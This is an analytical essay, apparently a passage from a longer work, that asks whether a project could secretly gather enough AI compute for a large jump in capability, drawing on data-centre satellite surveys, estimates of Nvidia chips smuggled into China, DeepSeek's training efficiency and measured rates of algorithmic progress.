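Construction plans suggest slower growth in the near future. In *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, published in June 2026, Cottier (2026) expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch expects Google's Goodnight site to reach 2 million H100e in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Growth from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in eighteen months would double capacity about every ten months. But a company that built as fast as xAI could start in autumn 2026 on a site that isn't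 in anyone's plans yet and still open it by early 2028.

Planned completion dates also slip. In November 2025 Epoch expected Microsoft to finish its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by September 2027, but a year later it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028.

### What a government could assemble

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 how much compute the US government could bring together if it treated AI as it had treated the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. They assumed that the government would take over private companies' AI hardware and spend up to 0.8% of national income a year, which was Apollo's share at its peak and would be about $244 billion in 2025. They estimated the number of chips separately, by projecting Nvidia's sales to American buyers to the end of 2027 and assuming that the project would get nearly all of those chips.

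The result was about 27 million H100e. Running at 40% of their 8-bit rating, these chips would do about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in a hundred days, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and 500 times that of the largest run when Berg and Ho wrote. They estimated that such a run would be about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the chips without any extra effort would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which would bring progress forward by about one year.

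Berg and Ho think power would not stop the project. The 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could claim it under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. They are less sure about the chips, because a crisis over Taiwan, one plausible reason for starting such a project, would also cut the supply from TSMC. They also warn that developers do several trial runs before a very large one, and that more chips do not make that sequence much shorter.

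If the world's stock of chips kept doubling every seven months from January 2026, it passed 27 million that summer, so a government could now reach that number sooner than Berg and Ho supposed. Private companies also have more chips than they supposed, so taking over those chips is still the main source of the gain. Governments can do that faster than anyone can build new data centres, and it is the most serious threat to premise 2. But Berg and Ho estimate that it would gain a government about a year, and a state could hardly seize every large company's data centres in secret, even if it hid how it used them.

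### Spreading a run over several sites

Developers complain about power more than any other bottleneck. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Epoch's article on decentralised training examines whether a developer could avoid the problem by splitting one training run among sites that each have some spare electricity.

During training, a model processes data in large batches and is adjusted after each one. Several sites can share a batch, as long as they combine their results before the next one begins. Epoch modelled a case with 10 GW of power spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power station with 300 to 800 MW to spare and linked by a total of 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and the exchange between sites about a fifth of a second. In the worst case, the exchanges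 would add five days to a 100-day run. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Nvidia has already tested a smaller version, training a model across two data centres a thousand kilometres apart. Epoch still expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get them, because more connections mean more failures and a network across many states needs many permits.

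This weakens the argument from power but not the one from chips. The 23 sites together would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's newer processors, at a cost of roughly $150 billion, and the developer would have to get them from the same factories as everyone else. The training run in Epoch's example would use 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's.

### How outsiders find the sites

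Epoch compiles its catalogue of data centres almost entirely from public sources. It learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or planning documents, and then looks at satellite pictures. Free, low-resolution pictures, taken every three days or so, show land clearing and new buildings, and Epoch buys sharper ones when it needs more detail. After the *New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's staff searched one county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

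Most sites can be identified by their cooling equipment. AI chips produce so much heat that the machinery to remove it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch counts the units and measures their fans to estimate the cooling capacity, and from that the site's power. At a Google building in Omaha it counted seven cooling towers and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Most estimates are rougher, and Epoch says that about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true power. Permits can also help with estimates based on diesel generators and gas turbines, because local authorities regulate their exhaust. For Colossus 2, Epoch calculated about 850 MW from the cooling and about 900 MW from the turbines, both consistent with the expansion SpaceX had described to investors.

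This works abroad as well. Epoch estimated that a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is about 78,000 H100 equivalents, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months at the speeds used above.

In November 2025 the catalogue had 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. A year later it had 96 sites, and Epoch put its share of the world total at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

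Most of the rest is not hidden. Epoch concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW when complete, and it has covered the United States much more thoroughly than other countries. It also has trouble with Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no fans visible from above. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

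Sales records fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-class chips. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China in general and about 3.4 million to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners. The chips with unknown owners number between hundreds of thousands and millions. An owner with even the lower number in one place could match Grok 4's training run, but nothing suggests that any single owner has that many.

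Anyone watching Colossus 2 from above could have seen construction about eight months before the first chips started work, and more than a year before the site passed half a million H100e. Satellite pictures can therefore give useful warning of a project that needs new buildings, but not of one that changes how it uses existing buildings. When Anthropic took over the original Colossus in May 2026, satellite pictures would have shown the same roof, fans and turbines as before, and outsiders knew of the change because the companies announced it.

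## Chips smuggled into China

Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China in breach of US export controls. This trade is the largest real-world test of premise 3, the claim that a project cannot get more hardware secretly.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of all advanced chips with certain characteristics. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened these controls from November 2023, and in April 2025 the department added a licence requirement for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. The department relaxed its policy in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell China the H200 and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips,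 such as the B200 and B300, remain banned. The bureau tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. They also need one to supply a data centre in any country that gives Chinese companies remote use of more than a set amount of compute, about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Before this rule, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips abroad legally.

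### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, roughly what xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, they would make up most of China's AI compute and about 7% of the world's.

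Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful sales channel and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total at each of these two points. For the first, its researchers added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. They lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to allow for unnoticed smuggling. The result was 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

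Epoch estimated the number of chips reaching buyers by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. The *Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave 700,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The final estimate is a weighted average of random draws from the two distributions, with more weight on the one based on allegations.

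The weakest step in Epoch's estimate is its guess at the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch uses a middle value of about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives the range as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged shipments really reached China, the total smuggled would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and about 190,000 at 80%. The last two figures are close to the ends of Epoch's range for the total, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate.

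Two cases also account for nine tenths of the allegations. One involves servers made by the American company Super Micro, which Epoch counts as 141,000 H100e. The other, counted as 111,000, involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it audited the company. Nvidia later said that it had found "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. To allow for this, Epoch let the number that reached China range from zero to 50,000. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls by about two fifths.

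Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch's report converts the figures to H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate, H100e | Epoch, H100e |
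|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch's figures are higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were recent models. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch based its count of sellers on the CNAS method.

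Trade statistics are a better check because they do not depend on anyone catching a smuggler. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At the price per H100e implied by Epoch's figures for the Super Micro case, the gap would equal about 180,000 H100e. Some of it may be ordinary servers, and customs records rarely match exactly, but these figures cover only one route.

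SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, gives a much higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the model, but counts only the power of the chips themselves. If the whole server is counted, at 10.2 kilowatts for eight H100s, 1.5 GW would run about 1.2 million H100s. SemiAnalysis's total extends further into 2026 than Epoch's, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the firm keeps much of its data for subscribers.

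### What Nvidia and officials say

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. He also argued that Blackwell racks, which are two metres tall and weigh a tonne and a half, were too bulky to smuggle. Bloomberg has since found two of the racks listed as loan collateral in Chinese bank documents, according to il Giornale's *Nvidia, trovati in Cina i chip esportati illegalmente*.

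Huang gave lawmakers a narrower defence on 1 December 2026. He said that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. Prosecutors treat Nvidia as a witness, and the attorney general, Todd Blanche, called it "a good corporate citizen". Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought Huang had shown "wilful blindness". The disagreement is about what Nvidia knew, and none of these statements includes a competing estimate of the number of smuggled chips.

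### Three cases and how they came to light

The largest prosecution is the Super Micro case, which the Justice Department announced in March 2026 in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the company and two other men of sending servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

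They did not explain in their announcement how the investigation started, but there were warning signs well before the charges. The manufacturer audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department inspected it too. Epoch notes that the department had put a hold on shipments to this buyer long before the indictment. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 MW of data centre capacity, while Thailand, where the buyer was reportedly based, has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

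In a smaller case, a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. By the time the department announced the case in December, it had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Epoch counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China.

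The Megaspeed investigation has led to no charges. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that, according to officials, the investigation began after the Commerce Department's monitoring systems detected suspicious activity in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and the Singapore police inspected the company. In November 2026 the US government confirmed that the criminal investigation was continuing.

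The department's cases cover 17 defendants in six investigations. Other countries are prosecuting too. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August, including a senior Nvidia manager, over 130 B300 servers. Tom's Hardware says 74 of the servers reached China, or about 600 chips at eight per server.

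### What the chips would be worth

If someone gathered all 660,000 H100e in one place and ran each at 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, about a third of an H100's 16-bit speed, the total would be 2.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would take about 25 days. It would take about 15 days with 8-bit numbers and the 30% utilization assumed earlier for Colossus.

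| Chips smuggled, H100e | Run the size of Grok 4's | Ten times larger | A hundred times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 57 days | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| 660,000 | 25 days | 8 months | 7 years |
| 1.6 million | 10 days | 3.4 months | 2.8 years |

Even at the top of the range, a jump that needs a hundred times Grok 4's training compute would therefore take nearly three years on the smuggled chips. The median is 60% of Colossus 2's capacity in July 2026. In two years, smugglers moved about as much compute as the world's factories were producing every ten days by mid-2026.

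Nobody has shown that the smuggled chips are in one place, and the evidence on sales suggests they are spread out. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Many of the sellers the *Wall Street Journal* contacted had a few dozen. One of the largest known orders through a broker was 2,400 H100s for an electrical appliance maker. At the same speed per chip, that company would need about nineteen years for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

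Chips from the smaller orders would be hard to combine after the sale. A training run needs fast links between its chips, and mixing old and new chips makes it harder to divide the work evenly. The owners would also have to stop using the chips for other work. The Chinese government could order the owners to hand them over, but it could hardly do so in secret.

A single large smuggling network could in principle have supplied a cluster able to train a frontier model of 2025. Tom's Hardware names the Chinese technology company Alibaba as the recipient of the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case. By Epoch's conversion, that is about 29,000 H100e, enough to do Grok 4's training run in about nineteen months. If everything the Southeast Asian buyer bought had gone to one site in China, that site would have had about 141,000 H100e and could have done the run in four months.

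### Speed and secrecy

Epoch's figure for 2025 works out at about 40,000 H100e a month. At that rate, a buyer who somehow obtained every smuggled chip would need more than two years to match Colossus 2, by which time the largest legal sites would be several times bigger. Smuggling is therefore no use to a project that needs a lot of new hardware within a few months, but it is useful to one that can start collecting chips years before the jump, because it doesn't need them until its AI reaches human level.

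But the more orders a project places, the more chances investigators have to discover it. Suppose a project wants 100,000 H100s and buys them in 42 orders of 2,400. If each order has a 10% chance of being discovered, independently of the others, the chance that all 42 stay secret is about 1%. If each has a 25% chance, it is less than one in 100,000. The orders would not be independent, though, especially if they all went through one smuggling network, which might escape detection entirely or be exposed by a single informer.

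Much of what outsiders know about the trade also comes from sellers, who advertise and can be reached by phone because selling these chips is legal inside China. A government buying for a covert project would not need to advertise, though its suppliers would still appear in Nvidia's sales records and in customs data. Open models are another source of evidence. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, reports that the researcher Will DePue examined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of several Chinese models and found signs of training on Blackwell chips, though the chips may have been in data centres abroad. Researchers would not have that evidence from a project that never released its model.

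The trade and some of the people in it became public, but the number of chips and the location of most of them are still unknown. Epoch's interval is 1.3 million H100e wide, which is more than the capacity of Colossus 2, so a cluster of 100,000 smuggled chips could exist without changing anyone's estimate. Premise 3 is therefore false unless it is qualified. A state's companies can secretly acquire enough chips for a large training run if they have a few years and a government that tolerates the trade. A company in a country that enforces the controls would find it harder. Whether a state could hide much more under a treaty with inspections is a separate question, because inspectors would look inside the country as well as at its suppliers.

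How quickly smuggling is detected matters as much as the number of chips. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly reached China in spring 2025. The manufacturer's audit came about three months later, and the public learned of the charges after ten months. A 25-day run would have finished before the audit. Investigators can still close the route. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues. That makes the next 100,000 chips harder to get but does not recover the ones already in China.

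## DeepSeek and how far better algorithms replace chips

A project that cannot buy or smuggle more chips can try to manage with fewer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known example. It released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, a version of V3 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, in January 2025. Both scored about as well on benchmarks as leading American models released four to seven months earlier, and DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at under $6 million. Many commentators concluded that AI developers no longer needed so many chips. If they were right, a project could make up for missing chips with better methods, which would cast doubt on premise 1 of the hardware argument.

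DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 is a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. It calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The natural comparison is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it used up to 16,000 H100s, and Willison gives the total as 30.84 million chip-hours. In the table below, a token is a word or part of a word, and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

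| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | up to 16,000 H100s |
| Chip-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million |
| Text read in training | 14.8 trillion tokens | about 15 trillion tokens |
| Parameters used on each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks with about an eleventh of the compute. It scored 64.4 against Llama's 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of competition maths problems. Llama did better in reading comprehension.

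Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating the compute used to train V3, but Epoch AI thought this implausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also supports DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours. It applies general formulas for training compute to a model with V3's design and gets about 2.5 million.

### Where the savings came from

Most of the saving came from a design known as mixture of experts. In an ordinary model such as Llama, every parameter is used for every token. DeepSeek divided most of V3's parameters into blocks, or experts, and added a small component that picks a few of them for each token. Most layers have 256 experts, and each token goes to eight of them, plus one more that handles every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

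Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If it had used all 671 billion parameters on every token, it would have needed 18 times as much. Llama uses about eleven times as many parameters per token as V3 and took about eleven times as much compute to train, so V3's use of only some of its parameters on each token explains nearly all of the gap in compute. Other developers had built models with this design by 2021.

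The drawback of this design is that the experts sit on different chips, so the data for each token has to travel between them, and the H800 is weak at moving data between chips. Epoch AI calculated that one part of this traffic could take more than 11 days on the cluster's slower network, and that all of it could take longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek had the chips exchange data while calculating, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Even so, Epoch estimated that the chips reached only about 23% of their rated speed.

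DeepSeek made up for that by doing most of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with 16-bit numbers. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one very large value can ruin the accuracy of all the others that share its scale. To prevent this, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, added up the results at higher precision, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. On smaller test models, the error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

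Dividing training compute by chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s per chip for both DeepSeek's and Meta's models, so the gain from 8-bit arithmetic roughly offset the extra traffic between chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) add in *DeepSeek Debates* that leading American developers had already trained with 8-bit numbers for some time.

Compressed attention saves hardware mainly when a finished model is running. A language model uses all the earlier tokens to choose the next one, and it keeps a record of each in the chip's memory. With a long text, these records fill the memory. V3 stores a much shorter version of them and expands it when needed, which takes some extra arithmetic. Patel and colleagues estimate that this cuts the memory for each query by about 93%, so each chip can serve more users.

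DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It mostly used tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with a known answer and code that has to pass tests. According to Epoch AI's reconstruction from DeepSeek's papers, the model writes many answers to each question, probably 64, and each gets a score. Training makes answers that score above the average for that question more likely and those below it less likely, with a penalty for changing the model too much at once. DeepSeek repeated this about 8,000 times. In a peer-reviewed paper covered by ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*, its researchers compared the process to a child learning a video game by collecting coins and running into enemies.

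If each round used 1,024 questions and the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the model generated about two trillion tokens in all. That would have taken roughly 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than a fifth of V3's training compute, and Epoch AI estimated the cost at about $1 million. Epoch took the number of questions from DeepSeek's earlier work, and half as many questions would halve the estimate.

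The cost could also be higher. Epoch assumed the chips ran about as efficiently as they had for V3, and dismissed a figure near 5% of rated speed as unrealistic. But *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a later Epoch article, treats 5% as plausible for reinforcement learning. At 5%, this stage would have cost about as much as V3's main training run. Either way, a developer that already had V3 could add strong reasoning for a few million dollars.

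### One run and a whole stock of chips

DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says in its report that this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 older A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted sales. The two companies use the chips for research, serving customers and trading on financial markets.

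The two costs differ by a factor of nearly 300 because they measure different things. V3's training run used about 4% of the estimated 50,000 chips for 57 days, or 0.6% of the computing time they provide in a year. The $1.6 billion is the cost of owning all of them for as long as they last. The $5.6 million figure is solid, since the model's published design implies nearly the same number of chip-hours. The estimate of 50,000 chips is much less certain because, like the firm's smuggling figure, it is hard for outsiders to check.

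A project that wants to develop its own methods would face a cost between these two. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, generated data and unreleased models. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the compute for developing V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. Patel and colleagues report that compressed attention alone took a team several months to develop.

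A project that only wants to reproduce V3 now needs DeepSeek's published report and about 2,000 chips for two months. DeepSeek needed several times that much chip time to develop the methods the report describes.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Comparing V3 with Llama exaggerates how quickly algorithms improved. Meta had chosen a simple design that took a lot of compute to train, so part of the elevenfold gap was a difference between two companies in 2024, not a change over time. If five months of progress explained the whole gap, the yearly rate would be about 350-fold, which is implausibly high. V3 is also only one case, and researchers need many models over several years to measure progress.

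In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, each recording how well a model predicted text from one of two standard collections. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% interval is five to fourteen months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. They measured only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the figure excludes gains like those from R1's reinforcement learning.

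To get around the problem of benchmarks going out of date, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model to place many benchmarks and AI systems on a single scale. This let them compare systems that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They estimated that efficiency improved about sixfold a year, with a wide margin of error.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate. The post covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training after pre-training. For each level of a combined benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. In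 an average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most, it falls about 60-fold. For the following year the author expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks on one scale | about 6-fold |
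| MIRI | Cheapest way yet to a level that others have reached, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Critics of the MIRI estimate are probably right that it is too high. They point out that later developers had more opportunity to tune their models to the benchmarks, and that benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also tend to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to running, so a measure of training compute misses it. The author counts reasoning as real progress in methods, which is fair, but a covert project would still need chips to run the model.

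The lower estimates are also shaky because they depend on the score that researchers choose as the target. Early models could reach an easy target just by using more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. If the target is hard, no amount of compute might have been enough for those models, and better methods seem to account for all the progress. Epoch AI warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could move some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the progress may be due to better data.

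Progress may also come in bursts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. Most of the rest came from the discovery that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. An average of threefold a year could therefore include years with almost no gain.

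The same paper found that better methods helped small models much less than models at the scale of modern training runs. With about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP of training, all the improvements it tested together gave about an eightfold gain. A project with few chips therefore may not get the full benefit of a better method, and may not notice in its small experiments that the method is better.

The assumed rate makes a big difference over two years. The next table starts with Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and uses the same assumptions as the Colossus calculation (8-bit numbers and 30% of rated speed).

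| Yearly fall | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a 100-day run | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 97,000 | 124 MW |
| 3-fold | 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10,800 | 14 MW |
| 6-fold | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,700 | 3.4 MW |
| 16-fold | 2.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 380 | 0.5 MW |

At the 16-fold rate, the cluster that DeepSeek used for V3 could train a model as good as Grok 4 in about a month. Even at the threefold rate, the 10,800 chips needed are less than 2% of Epoch's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China, and 14 MW is far less power than the sites that Epoch's satellite survey concentrates on would use. So premise 3 is very weak for a project that aims only to match what the leaders could do two years ago.

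### Catching up and leading

Denain and Wu list the main advantages that a developer trying to match an existing model has over the one that built it. The follower can pick up ideas from publications and rumours, study how the leading model behaves, or train on that model's outputs. It also knows what is possible, so it knows where to concentrate its effort.

If these advantages are large, followers should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu found a higher share at MiniMax than at OpenAI, but Z.ai's was not clearly higher. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models, and it falls to about 12% without those models. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

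R1's timing is better evidence. OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, four months later. Patel and colleagues attribute this speed to the method being new, so that a little compute still brought large gains. They expected followers to take longer once developers had used up the easy gains. o1 scored higher than R1 on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek published both models' scores. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency.

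A project that jumps to superintelligence would be the first to get there, so it would have nobody to copy and the 16- to 60-fold rates do not apply to it. The threefold and sixfold rates fit better, although they also describe how fast the cost of reaching known levels falls. Better methods alone would close a hundredfold gap in about four years at threefold a year, or about two and a half years at sixfold. Both figures assume that progress would keep its present pace without new chips.

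Better methods also help the leader, who can use them on more hardware. Genewein and colleagues' estimates for hardware and spending imply that the physical compute used to train the largest models grows about 14-fold in two years. After two years at the threefold rate, a follower could match Grok 4 with 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but a leader on that trend would be training with 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the same improved methods. Patel and colleagues describe the same pattern in the industry, where developers have spent the savings on more capable models and total spending has kept rising. Grok 4 came out about seven months after V3 and used 150 times as much compute.

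Fast catch-up does weaken the hardware argument in another way, because a shortage of chips might delay the first superintelligence but would not keep the technology limited to a few organizations for long. Suppose one company reaches superintelligence with a huge cluster, and the compute requirement then falls 16-fold a year. A project with a hundredth of the chips could follow in about 20 months, and the leader's success would help it choose which methods to pursue.

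### How far behind open models are

Many of the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, come from Chinese companies with fewer chips than their American rivals, so these models are a good test of how well followers do. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the strongest open-weight models had trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of four months since January on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In an earlier Epoch comparison the gap was three months, so it is not obviously closing.

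Lags are longer for hacking skills. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on these skills. The Decoder reports that the British institute and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that it was the best open model on a set of real weaknesses in the Chrome browser but still far behind the leading American models.

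Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can make it look smaller than it is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines each open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then scored 60. The gap has also varied a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

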